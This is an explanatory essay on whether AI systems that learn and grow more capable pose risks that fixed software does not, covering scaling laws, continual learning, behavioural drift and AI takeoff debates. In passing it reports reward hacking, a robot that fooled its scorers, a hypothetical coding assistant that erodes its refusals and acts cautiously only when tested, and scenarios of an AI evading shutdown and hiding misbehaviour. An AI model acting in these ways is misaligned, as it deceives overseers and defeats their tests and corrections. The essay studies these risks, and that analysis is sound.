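# Do learning systems that grow more capable create risks that static software does not?

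## How ordinary software changes and how learning systems change

Most computer programs keep doing what a person wrote them to do until a person rewrites them. Learning systems, the kind of software behind chatbots, image recognition and coding assistants, get their behaviour from training on data, and more training or better equipment can give them new abilities. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether this creates new risks. Some think software that gains abilities brings a kind of risk that older software never posed. Others think the gains follow trends regular enough for developers to plan around. Still others point out that ordinary programs also change, fail and surprise their owners, sometimes causing enormous losses.

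### A tax calculator and a trained model

Static software behaves as its written code dictates until a person changes that code. In an income-tax calculator, for example, a programmer writes a line that charges 20 per cent on earnings between two thresholds, and anyone who knows the programming language can find it. When the government raises the rate to 22 per cent, the programmer changes one number. The lines for pensions and student loans stay the same, and a colleague can compare the old and new files to see exactly what changed.

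Much of computer science has aimed at modular systems, whose parts a programmer can change one at a time with predictable effects on the whole, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes in an explainer on language models. Real programs are messier, and a change to one part can unexpectedly break another. Programmers usually treat behavior that nobody can trace to a particular part as a bug.

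A large language model, the type of learning system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a mathematical function full of random numbers called weights. A big model has billions or trillions of them, each controlling how strongly one unit in the network influences another. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. A standard procedure called backpropagation then calculates which way to adjust each weight to make the correct word more likely. The developer repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Programmers specify how the network learns, but they don't enter facts, such as that apples grow on trees, or specify how the network will get its results. A new model's abilities are therefore "discovered, not designed," in a phrase CSET quotes.

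A learning system's finished file is a very long list of numbers, with no line that sets the tax rate or makes the system refuse to help a burglar.

To teach the model the new tax rate by training, a developer supplies examples and the training procedure adjusts the weights. Those same weights also determine how well the model writes French and how politely it answers, so the update can affect these too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a publication that covers AI, describes the best-known side effect, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network had learned before. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large modern models. The developer has to run the model to find out how its behaviour has changed. Comparing the old and new files is little help, because a great many numbers may have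 moved slightly and nobody can tell from them what the model will do differently.

### What happens in training

Developers call the first and largest stage pretraining. They track its progress by the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The loss falls smoothly as developers add data, weights and compute (the amount of calculation). A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to these quantities.

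Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human judgements, which is how developers get a chatbot to be courteous and to refuse dangerous requests, or from an automatic check. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, describes applying the method to programming by setting a thousand AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) to work on a thousand identical copies of a software project with one feature missing. An automatic check can reward only what it measures, so a model may earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking.

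Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable in ways that its pretraining loss does not reflect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Along the way the developer saves copies of the weights. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and one of them eventually becomes the product.

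### Train, freeze, evaluate, release

A commercial model usually goes through four steps, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developer trains CodeBot on code up to a cut-off date, freezes its weights, tests what it can do and what it refuses to do, and releases it. While people use it over the following months, the developer gathers feedback and trains a second version, then tests and releases that.

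A released model is frozen if its weights do not change while people use it. This is easy to overlook, but the value of testing depends on it. If a government institute tests whether CodeBot will write malware, it examines the same model that customers will get, so the result holds until the next version. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, the system has looked up the name in stored notes and placed it in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time.

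*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, models a system's answer to an input *x* as a random draw from a distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state: its weights, its stored memories and the earlier turns of the conversation. If *z* never changes, two people who send the same *x* on different days have the same odds of getting any given answer. If *z* changes with experience, those odds may differ, and a test run at release describes only the system's state at release. Hardly any commercial chatbot is frozen by this standard, because each turn of a conversation changes *z*. But most people in the field call a system frozen if its weights don't change, and these chatbots' weights don't.

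### Four ways to become more capable after the test

The simplest way to change a learning system is to replace its model. The developer trains a new one, and users get it through the same interface. Old test results are then weak evidence about the new model, but the replacement is at least a natural time to run new tests. Users may not notice the switch, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says developers reveal little about how often they update their models.

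A developer can also retrain the model it already has, often on feedback from users. Further training on a small set of data is called fine-tuning, and customers can do it too. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets customers adjust Gemini models with low-rank adaptation, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to Transformer, this works well for small changes but cannot turn a model into something very different. Engram, a start-up founded in 2025, goes further. It trains pretrained models on a customer's own information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, so that some of what the organisation knows is stored in the weights as well as in its files. Any tests the original developer ran were done before these changes.

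A model can become more capable without any change to its weights. One way is to improve its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model that let it do longer tasks. Sometimes a better prompt is enough. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics and which researchers discovered only after they had trained the models. Memory is the most common addition. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, mentions that ChatGPT retains details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes on their preferences and feedback. More running time also helps, since a model can use it to try several approaches and check its work. Some software that doesn't learn also benefits from more time. A hand-written chess program plays better when it has longer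 to search, although a tax calculator returns the same sum however long it runs.

The remaining way is continual learning, in which the weights themselves update from new experience while the system is in use. CodeBot's weights are then never frozen. They shift each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so by month six CodeBot differs from the version that the evaluators saw. These changes are also harder to undo. Someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

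Replacement, retraining and better scaffolds were all in ordinary commercial use in late 2026, but continual learning was on sale only in narrow forms. The coding-tool company Cursor updates its autocomplete model several times a day, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports a continual-learning feature in MVTec's factory image-recognition software. Sources from the past year agree that general-purpose models did not yet learn continually. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that no lab had released one that did. In January 2026 the Oxford initiative said that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable models, and a few months later Pacchiardi and colleagues described changes to weights after release as a subject of research. In August the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*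 still treated continual learning as a future development.

Companies are trying to build AI systems that improve themselves. Investors put $110 million into one such firm, Noeri, in November 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*). Noeri's website, *The plural of intelligence*, promises business AIs that learn from every task and correction and refine their skills and tools. Researchers would call these self-evolving agents, meaning agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or procedures from experience. But this is a vendor's promise about specialised systems. So the best reading is that no general-purpose model on the market in late 2026 rewrote its own weights as people used it, though developers do not publish everything they run internally.

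One obstacle to continual learning is forgetting. Another is that changing a model's weights takes a huge number of examples. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, this is why the continual learners that companies have shipped so far all learn one thing from millions of users rather than different things for each. A model picks up new material far faster from its context window, but this uses far more memory. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, calculates that every token (a word or part of a word) in the context takes up 320 kilobytes, while the weights have room for about 0.075 bits per token of training text, a ratio of about 35 million to one.

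People in the field disagree about how well notes and long contexts can substitute for updating a model's weights. In Patel's analogy, students who have never touched a saxophone each get one attempt and leave written advice for the next, but no amount of advice will make the last one play well on the first try. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that learning in context probably recombines what a model already represents, while new weights could form abstractions it never had. By contrast, the researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, thinks developers need only keep scaling up present systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. If Lambert is right, much of what people expect from continual learning, and some of what they fear from it, could come without any change to the weights.

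### Capability surprise and behavioural drift

A learning system's behaviour can change after a test, as well as its abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities, what it can potentially do, from its propensities, what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses, how honest it is and how it makes decisions. A capability surprise occurs when a system turns out to be able to do something its designers did not expect at that time. Behavioural drift is a change in what the system tends to do, across updates or during use.

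The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses two thought experiments to show how CodeBot, a system that learns from its users, could change. In the first, many users are security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate professional reasons. CodeBot becomes better at exploiting such flaws than its evaluators found it to be, though nobody set out to teach it that. In the second, users argue when CodeBot refuses a request. Most are annoyed developers with a legitimate purpose, but the training favours satisfied users, so over thousands of conversations CodeBot refuses less often. The Initiative adds that the weights behind refusal are not isolated from those behind the system's other behaviour; they are the same weights. Harmless drift has already occurred in ordinary retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began to mention goblins more often after developers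 rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality.

Capability surprises and drift require different evidence. To show a capability surprise, a researcher needs a prior expectation and a result that exceeded it. The system itself need not have changed. Step-by-step prompting, for example, brought out mathematical skill in models whose weights stayed the same. Surprises are also hard to rule out because, as CSET observes, a test can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent. To show drift, a researcher only needs to take the same measurement twice, for example by giving the January and June versions of a system the same thousand requests and counting the refusals. A system could drift a long way without gaining any abilities, or double its score on a mathematics test without changing what it refuses. Proof of one is therefore not proof of the other, although the worst case,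 in which a system becomes both able to do damage and willing to help with it, requires both.

A danger found in a learning system does not necessarily come from learning. Suppose a national tax authority runs every assessment through a calculator whose rules programmers wrote by hand, and one threshold is wrong. Millions of people get the wrong bill, though no part of the program has learned anything. If the same office used a language model, many of its possible failures would be just as familiar, such as a stolen password, a server outage, or a clerk who trusts the screen too much. These risks come from how much depends on the system. To identify the risks that come from learning itself, a fair comparison has to hold that dependence constant and vary only whether the system learns.

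## The case that learning systems bring a new kind of risk

Suppose two tax offices depend equally on their software, but one uses a program written by hand and the other uses a trained model. People who think learning brings its own kind of risk say the second office is in a worse position, because nobody, including the developer, knows in advance everything the model can do, and the model may change after someone has checked it. Versions of this argument go back to the first years of computing.

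### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The argument starts with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Turing (1950) suggested writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, much as reinforcement learning does today. He wrote that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone who uses a computer for a calculation wants a clear mental picture of its state at every moment. Turing did not call this dangerous. He thought the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, and he admitted that programmers struggle to get a clear picture of even an ordinary calculation.

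Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and he thought this was dangerous. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. His main worry was that a machine could act faster than people could understand it, so their criticism would come after the damage. He imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises output, and whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

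That factory doesn't need to learn anything. A fixed program with a badly chosen goal would ruin its owner just as quickly, so the example concerns automation in general. Wiener's evidence about learning came from checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move using fixed weights for features such as pieces won and freedom to move. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights best fit the games that were won, and plays on with those. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written one. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without saying how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play it could play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape their makers' "completely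 effective control".

Samuel did not accept this account of what machines like his could do. In a reply in *Science* that September (extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), he wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", although he also faulted Wiener for assuming in 1952 that computers would never be able to do certain difficult tasks.

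Both men could be right about the checkers program. Samuel supplied the learning procedure and the list of features, but the program found the winning weights. He could hardly have supplied those himself, since he played worse than the program did. His reply is true of the procedure, but it does little to help anyone predict what the procedure will produce. His confidence was still reasonable in 1960, because a program that adjusts weights on his list of checkers features can only get better at checkers. A model that trains on text about every subject is not limited to one domain in this way.

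### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, which builds such models, gave the view its modern form. The paper argues that developers can use scaling laws to accurately forecast a new model's loss, a measure of its average prediction error, but can't forecast which particular things the model will be able to do. It compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so the model's ability at that task can change quickly while its average performance changes smoothly.

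GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition rose sharply with the size of the model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Researchers dispute whether jumps like this are real or come from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. But the case for a new kind of risk does not depend on who is right because, as CSET notes, people cannot predict abilities they never thought to measure, and this is just as true of abilities that grow slowly.

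An experiment in the same paper illustrates this point without a sudden jump in ability. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models a few examples and asked them to predict whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They think no machine-learning system should do this job. Larger models were more accurate, and the largest, with 52 billion weights, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent of COMPAS, a scoring tool built for this task. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although its false-alarm rates were higher than the model's for both groups.

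COMPAS already had this bias, so it is not a new kind of harm. But the makers of COMPAS knew they were building a tool to score defendants. Nobody trained the language model to do that, and the researchers discovered this ability only because they asked the model to use it.

Ganguli and colleagues also think that being able to predict a model's overall performance drives companies to keep building models whose particular abilities they cannot foresee. A company can calculate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be overall, which makes it a less risky investment.

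Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discusses what emergence means for forecasting in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, part of his 2022 series *More Is Different for AI*. He uses "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale. One of his examples is grokking, in which a network learns a better solution after it appears to have finished learning. On certain logic and mathematics problems, a network may answer every training example correctly after 1,000 steps of training but still fail on nearly all new ones. At around 100,000 steps its score on new problems suddenly rises, and by a million it is almost perfect. Someone who tested the network at 50,000 steps would have thought it had only memorised the answers.

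Steinhardt lists four large shifts of this sort, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He uses them to argue that extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. Four dates are weak evidence, and he says the list probably suffers from selection bias. The shifts of 1995 and 2015 also seem different from a trained system surprising the people who trained it, because they came from cheaper storage and faster computers, which changed the methods researchers could use.

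The series then argues that some important failures will not be present in any existing system and may appear too quickly for developers to wait and see. Steinhardt still thinks well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones, and calls this his biggest disagreement with people who approach AI more as philosophers than as engineers.

### The argument in six steps

Someone who holds this view could put it as five premises and a conclusion.

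1. Developers discover what a learning system can do; they do not specify it.
2. A test describes the version that the testers examined, in the set-up they used.
3. Later versions, and later uses of the same version, differ from what they tested.
4. Some of the new abilities are dangerous.
5. Developers build safeguards for the abilities they know about.
6. So a dangerous ability can arrive before its safeguard.

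The conclusion follows, but it is modest, because a single case would make it true. How worrying it is depends on how often this happens, how long the gap lasts and how much damage someone could do in the meantime, which are all questions of fact. Suddenness matters here only because it gives people less warning.

Few people dispute that developers discover a system's abilities, because that is how training works. How well they can predict those abilities is an empirical question. Almost by definition, a test covers one version of a system in one set-up, but researchers can check whether later versions and uses differ enough to matter.

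There is some evidence that the later uses of a learning system create risks that static software does not. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper about the most capable general-purpose models, compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available. Users also find behavior that developers missed. Years after the release of GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic, so a product that looked narrow gave them access to the underlying model's full range of abilities.

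In 2023, the claim that some new abilities are dangerous was largely a prediction. *Frontier AI Regulation* said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which made what Anthropic (2026) called a "striking leap" over its predecessor on many tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable computer networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

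The case is a good example of developers discovering a plainly dangerous ability. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion, because Anthropic found the ability in time to keep the model from general release, and withheld the model partly for that reason. Anthropic had less warning of the model's behaviour. It ran a 24-hour review before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

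The premise about safeguards is the easiest to attack, because it describes only what developers usually do, and they could do more. Some safeguards limit even abilities that nobody has noticed. Keeping a model off the internet, for instance, limits every ability that needs the internet. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that safeguards ought to cover unknown abilities, but argues that this is hard, since users keep finding ways round the protections that developers train into a model. It adds that once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, it is too late to keep a newly discovered dangerous ability from criminals. For these reasons the paper calls regulating such models "fundamentally different" from regulating other software.

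Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thinks the usual way of regulating products does not work for advanced AI. A car maker builds a car, tests it and sells it if it passes. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Korzekwa objects that an advanced AI system might do harm during development, and that its behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide to its behaviour in use. He cites a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback, but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people scoring it think it had succeeded.

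### How a test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative devised CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users, to show how this could happen through ordinary use. Evaluators test CodeBot before it goes on sale. They correctly find that it refuses to write malware and explains why, that it gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws and adds suitable warnings, and that it writes secure code by default.

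As CodeBot learns from its users, it gets better at exploiting flaws and refuses less often, so the findings about its limited ability and its refusals go out of date. The six-step argument doesn't cover this weakening of refusals. It describes a safeguard that comes too late, but CodeBot had its safeguard from the start and lost it as it learned to be helpful. CodeBot could also lose the safeguard through forgetting. The Initiative notes that if new training can overwrite a network's old skills, it can overwrite the safety training too.

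Testing CodeBot again might not expose the change. In a further scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answers them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Korzekwa recounts a similar case in simulated evolution, in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria had the simulation pause at every mutation, measure the mutant in a separate test environment and delete it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady at first, then began to climb. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing in it. A learning system might similarly learn to pass even continuous checks.

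CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how fast refusals would erode or whether a developer watching for erosion could prevent it. But developers already do further training that rewards satisfied users, so they can test the prediction that such training erodes refusals.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, holds a much stronger version of the view. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some AI system will eventually become able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, far beyond anything in its training. He argued that as it does so, it will lose the good behaviour its developers trained into it. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In his phrase, capabilities generalise further than alignment, where alignment means that a system pursues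 what its makers want.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Those drives led to more descendants while the apes were not very clever. Humans later became clever enough to understand reproduction and pursue it deliberately, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Their intelligence extended to tasks they had never been selected for, such as building rockets, but their behaviour no longer matched what selection had rewarded.

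Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues the goals it is given in English, lets designated characters shut it down, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. When the AI later becomes far more capable, its learned ability to judge situations accurately carries over to the wider world, but its willingness to be shut down does not, and it may start to deceive its operators.

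He attributes the difference to what training teaches. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as the rules of arithmetic are the same whatever a person counts. So a system that learns to think well in training will tend to think well elsewhere. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its makers prefer. A system can think well while pursuing many different goals, and avoiding shutdown helps with most of them. This gives a capable system a reason to get around whatever training taught it to accept shutdown.

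Soares often hears the objection that some larger body, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could keep the new one in check. He answers that humans broke sharply with earlier trends among animals, for example in how fast and how high they can travel. His critics reply that natural selection was not a very intelligent process, or that human culture made the difference and AI will have no second culture to invent. Soares does not answer these replies, except to remark that refusing to believe in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. He also concedes that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can see the difficulty coming and adjust their training.

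So his case rests heavily on one historical example and an abstract argument about what training teaches. Others defend the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. The review is mostly pessimistic.

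A person could reject all of this and still accept the six-step argument, which requires only that a safeguard come too late. The six-step argument is also easier to test, because researchers can examine existing systems to see whether retraining weakens refusals, or how long a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. Soares expects systems to do better and better on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, so good results do not reassure him. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting until it is too late. He says that a better scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, although he cannot say in advance which levels.

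## The case that progress in ability is predictable

The opposing view relies on scaling laws, which have let developers forecast a model's average performance before they build it. People who hold this view also expect most new abilities to appear in weak forms first. If they are right, developers can measure an ability while it is still harmless, predict its growth, and have a safeguard ready before it becomes dangerous.

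### How a scaling law works

To calculate a model's loss, researchers go through a test text token by token. Each time, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gave it 10 per cent has a loss of 2.30. The model's loss is the average over the whole text.

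Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights (excluding those that encode the vocabulary) and measured their losses. Each time they multiplied the compute by a given factor, the loss fell by about the same percentage, whether the models were small or large. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, had little effect on the loss, so a forecaster could ignore most of the design and look at a few large quantities, such as compute.

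The usual general form of the law is

L = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is a floor. Some loss remains however much compute a developer spends, because nobody could guess every next word of a text. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible error. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log a − b·log C, which is a straight line. A developer can therefore train several small models, draw the line through their results and extend it to a model that does not exist yet.

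Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at 0.05, but their formula had no floor, so the 11 per cent cut applied to the whole loss, though they knew the trend would have to level off eventually.

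Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor and split the reducible error in two. From more than 400 models they estimated

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first fraction is the error that comes from having too small a model, and the second comes from too little training. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. With the best trade, b works out at (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15, and ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 30 per cent.

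That sounds much better than 11 per cent, but it is 30 per cent of a smaller quantity. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total by about 4 per cent. (These constants are rough. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and found that they fitted it poorly.)

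Chinchilla was itself a test of a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a little over three times. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute as Chinchilla but had four times as many weights and about a fifth of the data. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, slightly worse than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

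For about two years, developers who followed the first scaling law built models that were too large for their training data. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such laws for safety, though a better scaling study exposed the mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the power law a local empirical model because its slope can change between experimental settings.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula fits the original data well as a whole, but gets worse at predicting large runs from small ones as the gap in compute widens. Trying too few training settings can also hide the pattern entirely. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models under different settings, such as how far each step moves the weights. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations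 of settings at each scale, but got an accurate one with 256.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a curve with a floor to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The company made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was accurate.

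OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions that are automatically checked. It based this forecast on smaller models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It reported that its forecast was very accurate for one group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

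Leaving out the hardest problems was sensible, because if small models never solve a problem, their scores are all zero and there is no trend to extend. But those are the problems a safety forecaster would most like to know about.

The report also names a task that was hard to predict. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, in cases where the result could be misleading. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to fail. This skill is harmless, but a forecaster could miss a dangerous one in the same way.

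### Christiano's argument for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects warning before very powerful AI arrives, for a reason that does not depend on any formula. A worse version of something is usually easier to build than the finished version, so someone can build it sooner. If it is nearly as useful, someone will, because many developers are competing and there is money to be made. Christiano imagines a company raising enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

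Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano thinks most earlier technologies also developed gradually, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

Christiano uses this to answer the comparison with human evolution, which Soares uses to argue for a sharp left turn. Christiano says natural selection never optimized for general usefulness, so usefulness could increase suddenly when it appeared as a side effect. He expects steadier progress from developers because they optimize for it directly.

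Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that there is usually a precursor but doubts that it gives much warning. He notes that a nuclear pile almost sustained a chain reaction only an hour before the first one did, and that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. He adds that an AI that could hide only most of its misbehaviour would have a reason to behave well and wait, so its operators might see nothing wrong until a later system could hide all of it. Astral Codex Ten reports the further objection that progress often looks smooth only after people have learned which quantity to plot.

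Hacking fits Christiano's account fairly well, since testers could watch the best models improve over about two years. But his argument is strongest for abilities that customers will pay for. He concedes that a technology often changes rapidly in features that nobody is trying to improve, and these include some dangerous abilities. For example, no customer is asking for a model that can tell when it is being tested, so that ability could develop quickly even if Christiano is right about the abilities that developers sell.

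Gradual progress can also be quick. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten describes a feedback loop in which early AI systems speed up AI research slightly and later ones do most of it. Each system is only a little better than the last, but the time between them shrinks. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time is more valuable while powerful systems are emerging than it is beforehand. Researchers can then study systems similar to the ones they worry about. If the gap between a harmless version and a dangerous one falls from two years to two months, the harmless version may still provide a warning, but researchers may have too little time to act on it.

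### From average error to dangerous abilities

People who think progress is predictable can concede that performance on individual tasks is noisy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that as models grow, they improve steadily at some tasks, level off at others and get worse at a few. Lourie and colleagues (2025) found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Some of the noise comes from the tests, because scores on multiple-choice questions also depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains.

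People who think progress is predictable allow for forecasting errors by leaving a safety margin. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and suppose the developer's past forecasts have missed by up to 10 percentage points. If it expects the next model to complete 35 per cent of the tasks, it can go ahead. If it expects 42 per cent, it builds the stronger safeguards first. On this view, developers can manage the risk much as engineers manage uncertain loads on a bridge.

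The plan is reasonable if the developer has a forecast for hacking. A forecast of average loss is no substitute because, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out, one task barely affects the average. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 1, the model would go from hopeless to fairly good at predicting them, but its average loss would fall by 0.000004, which is too little to see on a graph. Kaplan and colleagues had recognised this problem in 2020.

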